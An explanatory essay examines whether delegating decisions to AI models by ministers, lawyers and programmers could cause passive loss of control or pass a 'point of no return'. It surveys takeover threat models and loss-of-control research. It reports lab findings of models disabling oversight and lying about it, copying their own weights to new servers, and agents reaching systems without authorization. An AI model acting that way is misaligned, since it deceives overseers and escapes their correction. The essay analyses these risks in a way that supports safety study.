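# Delegation of decisions to AI models by politicians, lawyers and programmers, and whether it could pass a point of no return

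## Delegation, loss of control and the question at issue

Delegating to an AI model means letting its output settle all or part of a matter that a person is responsible for deciding. Politicians, lawyers, judges and programmers now do this with parts of their work, some of it consequential. Some writers on AI risk argue that people could gradually lose control over AI systems through such delegation, before any system exists that could seize control. They fear that this could pass a point of no return, after which people can no longer significantly change the outcome. Whether the evidence supports that fear depends on what people hand over and what they keep.

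The systems in question are mostly language models. Developers train a language model on very large quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped guide, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A language model can write fluently whether or not what it writes is true, and it sometimes presents a false statement or an invented source as fact, an error known as a hallucination. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take actions over many steps. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes in its definition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight".

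### Four levels of delegation

Suppose a government pays pensioners a heating allowance. A minister must set the income above which a household loses it. A lawyer represents a widow whose application the pensions office turned down. A programmer maintains the software that works out who qualifies. All three use the same language model, and each can choose how much to delegate to it.

At the first level, the model gives advice. The minister asks for the arguments for and against a lower limit, the lawyer asks which earlier judgments might help her client, and the programmer asks why the software miscounts widows' pensions. The model's answers determine which considerations come up, but the three people do the rest. The minister picks the figure, the lawyer looks up the judgments and chooses her ground of appeal, and the programmer writes the correction.

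At the second level, the model drafts the minister's speech, the lawyer's brief and the corrected code. People still choose the aim, but the model determines the wording, the order of the argument and many details that nobody asked for. The draft also sets the default, because whatever its reader does not remove stays in. Hallucinations are a particular hazard here. The brief can cite a judgment that no court gave, and the citation will remain when the brief is filed unless the lawyer looks it up.

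At the third level, the model decides and a person signs off. The minister supplies the budget tables and asks what the limit should be. The lawyer asks whether to appeal. The programmer tells an agent to make the software comply with the new rules and leaves it to work out what that requires. Each of them receives a finished answer and can still refuse it, but how much that power matters depends largely on how carefully they read the answer before signing.

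At the fourth level the model acts before anyone reviews its decisions. The ministry's system adjusts the limit every month to keep the scheme within budget, the law firm's agent files an appeal for every client who fits a profile, and the coding agent changes the live software overnight. People set the budget, the profile and the permissions and decide whether to keep the model running, but they leave the individual cases to it. They may look at the results afterwards, when the payments have already gone out.

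These levels describe acts, and one person can pass through all four in a day. They do not measure the stakes. An agent that renames files without review works at the fourth level, while a head of government who asks a chatbot about a military strike stays at the first. The border between drafting and deciding is the hardest for outside researchers to locate, because a reader of a published text cannot tell whether the minister who signed it weighed every line of the AI's draft or skimmed it.

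### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behavior if it acts in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed the last condition to require that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. This matters for delegation because the new wording also covers arrangements that people could undo in principle, but only with ruinous consequences.

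Active loss of control occurs when an AI system evades or resists human oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Somebody may have designed or instructed it to do so. Researchers worry more about the unintended case, in which the system is misaligned, meaning it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

Passive loss of control happens without any resistance from the system, and the 2025 edition describes two routes to it. People may hand important decisions to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Or they may stop exercising oversight that is still possible, because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. The concern draws in part on research into automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than the evidence warrants. Competition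 can also lead a company or a government to delegate more than it would like, because it fears falling behind a rival.

The ministry could lose control of the heating allowance in this way. After ten years of monthly adjustments, nobody there can work out why the limit is what it is, the officials who used to calculate it have retired, and each new minister lets the system run. The system would still stop if someone ordered it to, but nobody is in a position to judge whether to give that order.

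Passive loss of control therefore does not require an AI system that is hostile or capable of taking over, so measuring what models can do will not settle the argument about delegation. Yet most research has focused on active loss of control. The 2025 edition covers the passive kind in one paragraph and devotes the rest of its chapter to active scenarios. The 2026 edition sets passive loss of control aside in a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy that partly covers similar scenarios. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, is a related idea on a larger scale.

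The two kinds of loss of control are also more closely connected than their definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes the importance of the processes the system touches, the resources it can reach and the actions it is permitted to take. Delegation can increase all three. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself to other computers, whereas a system with access to cloud computing infrastructure has many. Each step from giving advice toward acting without review can therefore make a misaligned system dangerous at a lower level of capability.

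### How near current systems are to takeover capability

Takeover-capable AI is AI that could seize and keep control against human opposition. It would have to hide its behavior from whoever monitors it, carry out long plans as circumstances change, and defeat attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying itself onto computers its developers can't reach. Persuasion would help, and so would situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. Bengio and colleagues stress that a system would need to use several of these capabilities together, in sequence and over long periods in the real world.

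They concluded in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of such capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. A model also copied what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But when models behave this way in the laboratory, they typically make basic mistakes or researchers detect them.

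*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, sorted 19 studies by eight properties that theorists consider necessary for active loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment. A single score of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". A study with mostly cautionary scores counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings, and the rating was "highly" plausible or implausible only if most scores were good.

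Uuk and colleagues rated six properties weakly plausible: agency, strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success) and goal misgeneralization (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to earn good results in training). They rated autonomous replication speculative because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible, although Bengio and colleagues state that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as situational awareness. A model that recognizes a published test may do so because the test was in its training data, and the most rigorous study, in which models failed, was designed to rule out that explanation. When Uuk and colleagues repeated the scoring with more generous standards, situational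 awareness became weakly plausible, the only property to change direction.

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The grade is low largely because the tests are artificial, and no study scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its low grades are no reason to relax about newer ones. It also leaves out passive and delegated loss of control.

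Evaluators who test models directly report a similar trend, but a faster one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the five best-performing models of the third quarter of 2025 on RepliBench, a set of tasks that measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the test, or that it would try to.

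Older findings about AI agents are going out of date fastest on the question of how long agents can work autonomously. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet do so for sustained periods, but also that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, that this growth was speeding up, and that recent models were above the earlier trend.

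AI laboratories' agents also reached outside systems without authorization during 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Whether such an event counts as "loss of control" depends on how the term is defined. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military AI, distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorized action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. Only the last would amount to takeover. None of the evaluations above documents it, but they do not show that it is far off either. The scientific panel that advises the United Nations (2026) warned in July that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and Rudaw, a news outlet, quoted its finding that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions.

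### Four questions to put to the evidence

If no system can yet take control, the argument about delegation turns on what people do with the systems they have. Four questions divide it up:

1. Do models in fact settle the decisions?
2. Do people still check what the models produce?
3. Can people still do the work without the models?
4. Can people reverse the arrangement?

Bad answers about settling and checking would show that oversight has lapsed, but not whether people could get it back. The other two questions cover that, and a point of no return depends on it.

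Most publicized cases concern careless use, and such cases can answer only the first or second question. If the widow's lawyer files the brief with the invented judgment in it, the filing shows that the model determined which authority the court would read about and that she did not check. It does not show that she has forgotten how to find a real judgment, or that her firm could not drop the model next week. If the judge catches the error, the case also shows that a later check still works. A thousand such filings would show that the carelessness is common, but not whether lawyers had lost the skill or could stop relying on the model. Known cases are also a skewed sample, since they come to light only when somebody notices the mistake.

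Evidence on whether people can do without the models has to compare their unaided work before and after a period of use, or compare users with similar people who never had the tool. Evidence on whether delegation can be reversed has to come from cases where somebody withdrew a system or tried to. Losing a skill and being unable to reverse the delegation do not always go together. A law firm whose staff all still write good briefs unaided may find that it cannot give up the model, because its competitors use one and charge less. A ministry that has lost the skill of setting the heating allowance can hire or train people to do it, provided that some people still have the skill and that the pensioners can wait.

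## What "point of no return" means and who proposed it

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gave the idea of a point of no return the form that many writers on AI risk now use. He argues that the date that matters is when people who work on AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That date may come years before any AI system holds political power, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work). He posted the essay in October 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, partly as career advice. Readers who expect AI systems to take over in fifteen years may not have time to finish a doctorate before working on the problem.

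He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Ord's example was climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that people may determine the outcome long before they feel it. Ord advised focusing on the period when people can still act, regardless of when the event itself would happen.

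### Three ways to run out of chances

Kokotajlo illustrates the argument with three imagined futures. In one, a laboratory has built a superhuman AGI and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it with what people intend. Rivals will soon finish their own versions and release them unaligned, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system would be strong enough to oppose these. They might take years to take over, but nobody can prevent it any longer. The takeover results from an unsolved technical problem and a race, and delegation plays almost no part in it.

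In the scenario closest to delegation, weak AIs, each good at a narrow range of work, have spread through the economy and begun to speed it up. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They are also so profitable that the people who make money from them defeat every political attempt to slow development or to keep AIs out of positions of power. The AIs do not have to resist these attempts themselves. People who see the danger wish they had done the safety research sooner, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

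In the remaining example, AI is still poor at most things, but factions with plenty of money and data use it to persuade people. Public debate becomes so tribal that governments and AI developers can no longer take a warning seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people who work on AI risk breaks up or becomes worse at finding the truth. People would keep all their formal powers but lose the judgment they need to use them, even if nobody had handed a decision to a model.

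Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to these futures. They show how the chance to act can vanish before an AI takeover, but they are not evidence that everyday delegation will make it vanish. In them, the loss of influence is a stage on the way to the takeover, which is worse. Writers on gradual disempowerment consider the loss itself a catastrophe, and worry about a society that hands over its decisions and never takes them back, even if no takeover follows.

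Despite the title of his post, Kokotajlo wrote that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years rather than on a single day, and that the loss might have begun years ago and still be going on. In a later edit, he also distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. The same distinction applies on a smaller scale. If a ministry cannot go back to calculating its heating allowance by hand because an earlier government closed the office that did it, AI did not make the change irreversible, even if AI now does the work.

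### The ball and the net

A reader commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that people have to intervene before an outcome arrives, but objected that Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as if it were a fact about the world. The reader argued that it depends on the means of whoever is trying to intervene.

The reader's example was a one-kilogram ball dropped from rest, which gains 9.8 meters per second of speed every second. When it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is supposed to stop it. Suppose the only means is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) exceeds a limit X. After t seconds the momentum is 9.8t, so the net can hold the ball until t = X/9.8. If X is 9.8, the net has to catch the ball within one second, while a net three times as strong has to catch it within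 three. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, it makes no sense to look up that point first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Delegation works the same way. The minister may have no way back once the officials who understood the heating allowance have retired, because she cannot train replacements before the next payment is due. But her government could borrow statisticians from another department, or parliament could abolish the income limit and pay every pensioner the same amount, which requires no model. Anyone who claims that a society has passed a point of no return therefore has to say who would try to turn back and how.

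Kokotajlo accepted the main point of the objection. He noted that he had defined the point relative to a "we", meaning a group or a single person who has some influence now and could come to have drastically less. The argument continued in LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, where the critic replied that influence in real settings is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable point, only a continuum of lost chances. A future historian could date a takeover, the critic argued, but not the point of no return. The critic added that a pessimist about AI should even conclude that most of the loss lies in the past. Some of it came when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

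Kokotajlo replied that he measured the loss against the influence people have now. They may have had far more five years ago, but the point of no return comes when they lose most of what is left. This answers the objection about the ancient Greeks, but it creates a problem for gradual delegation. People who have lost most of their influence without noticing will measure from what remains, and they can keep believing that the point of no return is still ahead.

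Another commenter described the opposite extreme, in which every physically possible action counts. There would then be hardly any point of no return, because somebody could always type the code of a safe superintelligence. The idea is useful only if it is limited to actions that real people might take, given what they know. The commenter suggested reading the post as a toy model, and Kokotajlo offered to label it as one, although he thought most readers had understood him.

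One commenter also raised the question of whether influence must shrink, contrasting the view that people can steer a little today and less each day after with the view that they understand very little today but will later know enough to do more. Both could be true of the same law firm, where partners might learn from experience where the model makes mistakes, while junior lawyers never learn to write a brief without it.

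### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour, who wants a pause in AI development, distinguishes a hard and a soft point of no return in his essay *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, which LessWrong readers were discussing by October 25, 2025. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. This is a form of active loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the capabilities it would require. The soft point comes when people could still turn AI systems off but will not. Alfour believes that AI risk circles underrate the soft point, that it is quite likely to come first, and that it is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

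He defined the soft point in two ways. In the LessWrong post that introduces the essay, it arrives when AI systems exist that people "will not want to turn off", perhaps because the economy, the armed forces, relations between states or people's love lives have become intertwined with them. In the full essay, it arrives when AI systems are so powerful that people can turn them off in theory, but too little "geopolitical will" remains to do it.

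Under the post's wording, a country passes the soft point when its people want to keep the systems running. But the essay's wording allows for a case in which most people want the systems gone and no government will act, perhaps because each fears falling behind a rival.

The post's wording also covers dependence that nobody has reason to regret. Hardly anyone wants to turn off the electricity grid, but people still control it, because they can close a dangerous power station or replace the company that runs it. People who are unwilling to turn a system off have lost control of it only if they have no other way to correct it and would keep it running even after learning that it did serious harm. Most statements about how much people like or need their AI tools are not evidence of this.

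Alfour's readers disagreed about where the threshold lies. One thought the world had clearly already passed the soft point. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew and then brought back because users liked it. But this reader preferred to place the threshold where a society's most powerful people lose the means to detect misalignment in an AI system or to respond to it. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development that Kokotajlo co-wrote, this happens when the people in charge clear a misaligned system of suspicion. They might have been willing to shut it down if they had known it was misaligned. The ministry that has forgotten how its own allowance works is in a similar position.

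### Which point would come first

Whether the hard or the soft point comes first depends on whether AI systems gain capability faster than people come to depend on them. Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, suggest that they may. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival, and even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of it. In most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI therefore exists before AI of roughly human level has finished spreading. He also expects people to be very slow to give AI control of important dangerous systems, and finds it plausible that a laboratory will have a superintelligence before that happens. In that case the hard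 point could come before the soft one.

Alfour could still reply that the soft point does not require AGI or the automation of half of all office work, because an army or a banking system could come to rely on much weaker AI. Alexander himself observes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way. He thinks the easiest route to a point of no return is an AI so good at persuasion that it convinces people not to stop it, which might happen before wide adoption or full superintelligence.

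Alexander's own definition combines features of the hard and soft points. People have passed the point of no return if they would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or it might control so much of the government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He gives a 25% chance that this point follows AGI by less than three years, 50% for less than ten and 75% for less than fifty. His most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s. He calls his estimate of the gap "hand-wavey", and it is a personal judgment not based on any measurement of delegation.

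Under his definition, people could pass the point of no return and come to no harm. They would lose the ability to correct a mistake, but there may be no mistake to correct. Given the effort companies now put into safety, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate the human population.

### Whether people could come back from the soft point

A system that has passed the hard point can stop people from turning it off. At the soft point, the obstacle is people's own unwillingness, which can change. One of Alfour's critics objected that political will may be missing today, emerge later and then disappear again, so it is unclear in what sense nobody can return. Alfour blamed his own writing and said he had meant only a state from which there is no going back. He answered that nobody may want to regulate AI at the moment, but everything could also become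 "so captive that there's not really any independent will to govern left anymore".

This answer supports the claim that the soft point is irrecoverable, but it weakens the claim that the soft point comes first. The soft point seems both early and permanent only if "soft" means ordinary reliance in the claim about timing and the captivity Alfour describes in the claim about permanence. Ordinary reliance can develop within a few years, and a scandal or an election might still reverse it. Captivity would have to extend to every institution capable of acting, from parliaments and courts to armies, in every country strong enough to matter. That would be much harder to reverse, but it would also take much longer to develop, and AI might reach the hard point first.

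Alfour thinks some smaller points of no return have already passed. He argues that a single G20 country could once have made it a priority to ban superintelligence and its precursors, or that any Western country could have decided to fight Big Tech and lead others in doing so. He now finds such leadership inconceivable, and asked his critic for a scenario in which it could happen. The critic suggested that Xi Jinping might decide superintelligence had to be stopped, demand international negotiations and threaten nuclear war. Mass unemployment might also bring opponents of AI to power through elections, although the critic worried that four years between elections could be too long. Or army officers might stage a coup and promise to stop AI. The critic admitted that none of these scenarios is pleasant, or sure to prevent a small group from building a superintelligence anyway.

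The scenarios are also speculative, but they count against the claim that turning back would be impossible, since they describe ways people could regain the will to act. Nearly all of them involve a disaster or the threat of force, which fits the weaker claim that turning back gets harder the longer people wait. That claim is still serious, because Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control if regaining control would be extremely costly, even if it remains possible.

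### Earlier warnings

Wiener did publish a warning in 1960, although Kokotajlo's critic listed his inaction that year among the lost chances. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, he argued that machines are dangerous because they act faster than people think. People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener compared them to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His point of no return falls within a single run of a machine, as when the ministry's system sends out a month's payments before anyone looks at them.

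The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, applied the worry to institutions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large programs that many people had built and patched over the years until nobody understood them. Organizations still relied on these programs for decisions, so nobody could know the criteria behind those decisions. Nobody dared to change a program's rules substantially, because doing so might break it beyond repair. He argued that once an organization had built a computer into enough of its vital parts, removing it would fatally damage the whole organization.

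Weizenbaum did not think this dependence had been inevitable. In his account, American government and business embraced the computer uncritically after the war and reorganized themselves around it. Society then needed computers to survive in the form that computers had helped to give it. His argument implies that society could end the dependence by changing that form, a possibility that talk of points of no return tends to hide. The ministry could do without its software if it also gave up an allowance too intricate to calculate without it.

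The closest earlier version of the soft point reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had discovered only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning in the passage deserved an answer.

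Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. People let the machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better. He does not expect people to surrender power deliberately, or machines to seize it. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control. People cannot simply turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

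Alfour's soft point depends on people's will, whereas in Kaczynski's version people have no practical choice. The two therefore require different evidence. To establish Kaczynski's version, somebody would have to show that people can no longer do the work themselves, while Alfour's soft point could be reached even if they still can. Kaczynski also assumes that machines decide better than people, which is a poor description of much delegation to language models. For example, a lawyer who files a brief citing a judgment the model invented has saved time but has not got a better result.

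## How delegation could remove human control without a takeover, and the objections

An AI model may replace human decision-makers because it is cheaper or faster, even if its decisions are no better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and each did what its users asked.

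### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of explicit controls, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think implicit controls, which come from institutions needing people, matter more. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to educate them and keep them willing to cooperate, even if its leaders care little about them. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on what companies sell. In the United States, labor has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

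If AI does the work, the implicit controls weaken without anyone repealing a law. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on revenue such as oil money and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that ran on AI would need its citizens even less, because it could also do without most of its officials and soldiers. Today soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and leaders who order them to must take that into account.

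Norway weakens the precedent, because it was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government can therefore stay responsive for reasons other than needing its citizens' taxes. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to run the country. No modern state has yet been able to do without its people's work entirely, so this step of the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

### Whether AI would replace people, and how fast

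Several pressures favor replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a new lawyer takes years to train. Employers owe minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for machines. According to Kulveit and colleagues, replacement can also begin before the machines are ready. A student who expects AI to take over legal research has less reason to learn it, and a law firm has less reason to teach it, so fewer people can compete with the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each act of delegation can seem rational on its own while making it slightly harder to act independently the next time.

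In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict instead that it will spread slowly and remain under human control. Organizations have to rearrange their work around a new technology, and they have most reason to be careful where mistakes would do the most harm. If this is right, the ministry that pays the heating allowance will have years to discover what its software gets wrong and to write rules for it.

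Slow diffusion would give people time to correct mistakes, but they might not use it. A law firm that gradually delegates more over thirty years can become as dependent on AI as one that makes the same change in five, with fewer people left who remember how the work used to be done. Whether people stay in control depends on what they gain by checking the AI's work. Competing firms may gain business by working carefully, or lose it because careful work takes longer.

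### A worked example: two firms that stop checking

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that give it up. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that would happen.

Two law firms use the same model to write briefs. Each would earn $10 million a year if checking and errors cost nothing. Checking every brief costs a firm $3 million a year. If it doesn't check, some of its briefs will cite invented judgments, and it will lose $5 million a year in refunds, fines and departing clients. If only one firm checks, the other can charge less and work faster, so it takes $4 million of business from its rival. The table shows what each firm earns, in millions of dollars a year.

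| | Firm B checks | Firm B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 3, B earns 9 |
| Firm A does not check | A earns 9, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If Firm B checks, Firm A earns $7 million by checking and $9 million by not checking. If Firm B doesn't check, Firm A earns $3 million by checking and $5 million by not checking. Firm A earns more by not checking whatever Firm B does, and the same is true of Firm B. So neither checks and each earns $5 million, although each would earn $7 million if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

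The result depends on how much errors cost. A firm that stops checking saves $3 million and also gains, or avoids losing, $4 million of business, so it will stop whenever errors cost it less than $7 million. If errors cost each firm less than $3 million, both firms are better off without checks, though their clients may not be. The firms are trapped only if errors cost each of them between $3 million and $7 million, because each then stops checking even though both would be better off if both checked.

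Fines could end the trap if they added more than $2 million a year to the cost of errors, because each firm would then check regardless of what the other did. Clients could also end it if they could tell which firm checks, because the trap disappears once the careless firm can win less than $2 million of business from the careful one. Two patient firms might also both keep checking, provided each can see what the other does. The first to stop gains $2 million a year until its rival follows, and from then on it earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept checking.

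Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also point out that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives. The pressure to reduce safety is strongest where errors are hard to trace, customers cannot see who checks the work, and no authority can impose a penalty. Rival armies meet these conditions better than rival law firms do, because no court can fine a state for relying too much on its targeting software.

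### What it costs to go back

Lawyers who stop checking briefs also stop practicing the skill. Suppose they lose 10% of their remaining skill each year, and rebuilding it from nothing would cost the firm $40 million. After t years without checking, returning to human checking would cost $40 million × (1 − 0.9^t), which is $4 million after one year, about $11 million after three and about $19 million after six.

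If both firms went back to checking, each would earn $2 million more a year, or $20 million over ten years. If they plan ten years ahead, going back is worth the cost for the first six years. After seven, it costs almost $21 million, which is more than the $20 million gain. The next table shows how many full years going back stays worthwhile under other illustrative assumptions.

| Cost of rebuilding the skill from nothing | 5% of skill lost per year | 10% lost per year | 20% lost per year |
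|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | always | always | always |
| $40 million | 13 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| $80 million | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |

If the firm can rebuild the skill from nothing for $20 million or less, it can afford to go back however long it waits. The cost will probably be that low while other people still have the skill, because the firm can hire them from a competitor, a university or another country. If every firm lets the skill lapse at the same time, there will be hardly anyone to hire, and the cost of rebuilding will rise just when every firm needs to do it.

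Even a firm that has lost no skill would not resume checking unless the other firm did too, because its earnings would fall from $5 million to $3 million. A law requiring both firms to check would solve that problem, but it would not restore any skill the firms had lost.

A firm may also notice the danger late, because delegation often improves results at first. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a person who does better work with AI in the short run but ends up less skilled. The model defines a crossing time, after which this person does worse than if they had never used AI.

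Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a more detailed model in which skill and delegation influence each other. H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, which happens only on the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − D, and is slow when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn from almost nothing. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability exceeds people's skill and when others are delegating too.

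In simulations of the model, skill drops abruptly as AI improves. On a scale where 1 is roughly the level of a human expert, average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, but is 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. Park and colleagues call the region around 0.85 a critical threshold and describe the dependent state beyond it as nearly impossible to leave.

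The model's equation gives a less gloomy result if people stop delegating altogether. With D at zero, skill rises from nothing to one half in about 4.6/α units of time, roughly twice as long as it takes to rise from one half to nine tenths. People in the model are trapped mainly because they keep delegating, since the AI remains better than they are. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more skill than the baseline.

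These figures are not forecasts. Park and colleagues matched the model to studies of doctors, students, pilots and GPS users by adjusting the forgetting rate in each field until the curve passed through a single observation, so a fit was almost guaranteed. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and scores may have fallen for many other reasons.

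### Whether owners and politicians would step in

An obvious objection is that people would notice if delegation were going wrong. Shareholders would see lower profits and ministers would hear from angry pensioners. They would still own the systems or hold office, so they could order a change. If the AI systems were obedient, owners could also ask them what was going wrong and how to fix it.

In the example of the two law firms, both owners can see that they earn $5 million when they could earn $7 million, but neither can fix this alone. They need a parliament or a court to impose a rule on both firms. The objection therefore holds for the economy only if the state still responds to the people who want the rule.

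Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would. They describe a state in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Citizens could question a human official about a decision, but an AI system's reasoning might be too complex for anyone to review without another AI system's help. The minister would still sign the new income limit, but she would have little basis for choosing a different one.

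*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one way a government's delegation to AI could end human control without a takeover. Public outrage shifts quickly from one issue to another, which makes careful deliberation look slow and expensive. The government then delegates more to AI, officials lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can contest the systems' decisions. It is plausible that governments would be tempted to do this, but the paper presents each step as if it had to follow from the one before. A government under public pressure can also respond by hiring more officials.

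Prosperity could hide the loss of human control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a simplified model they present, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has automated all work. Good wages today would then not be evidence against the theory. Because the theory is compatible with both prosperity and decline, it needs another test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.

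The objection also applies more to owners than to everyone else. If a few people kept control of obedient AI systems, most others could lose their influence without humanity as a whole losing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues treat this concentration of power as a separate danger from a handover to the systems. The difference may be small for a pensioner who cannot get an answer about her heating allowance.

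### Keeping control without controlling AI

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. This requires four things:

1. being able to set goals and change them later
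2. a working loop of observing the situation, deciding what to do and acting
3. enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
4. parts of the system whose own goals fit the overall goal well enough

By this definition, the minister can control whether pensioners keep warm without understanding how the model sets the income limit. She has to know how many of them live in cold homes and have some way to act on that, such as changing the rules or paying for fuel directly. This is a good answer to the claim that every opaque system is a loss of control, since people have long depended on experts and machines they did not understand.

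But the loop can fail if the ministry delegates all of it. If the same model sets the limit and writes the reports on cold homes, a single error can harm pensioners and keep the minister from finding out. To keep control, the ministry needs at least one source of information and one way of acting that don't go through the model.

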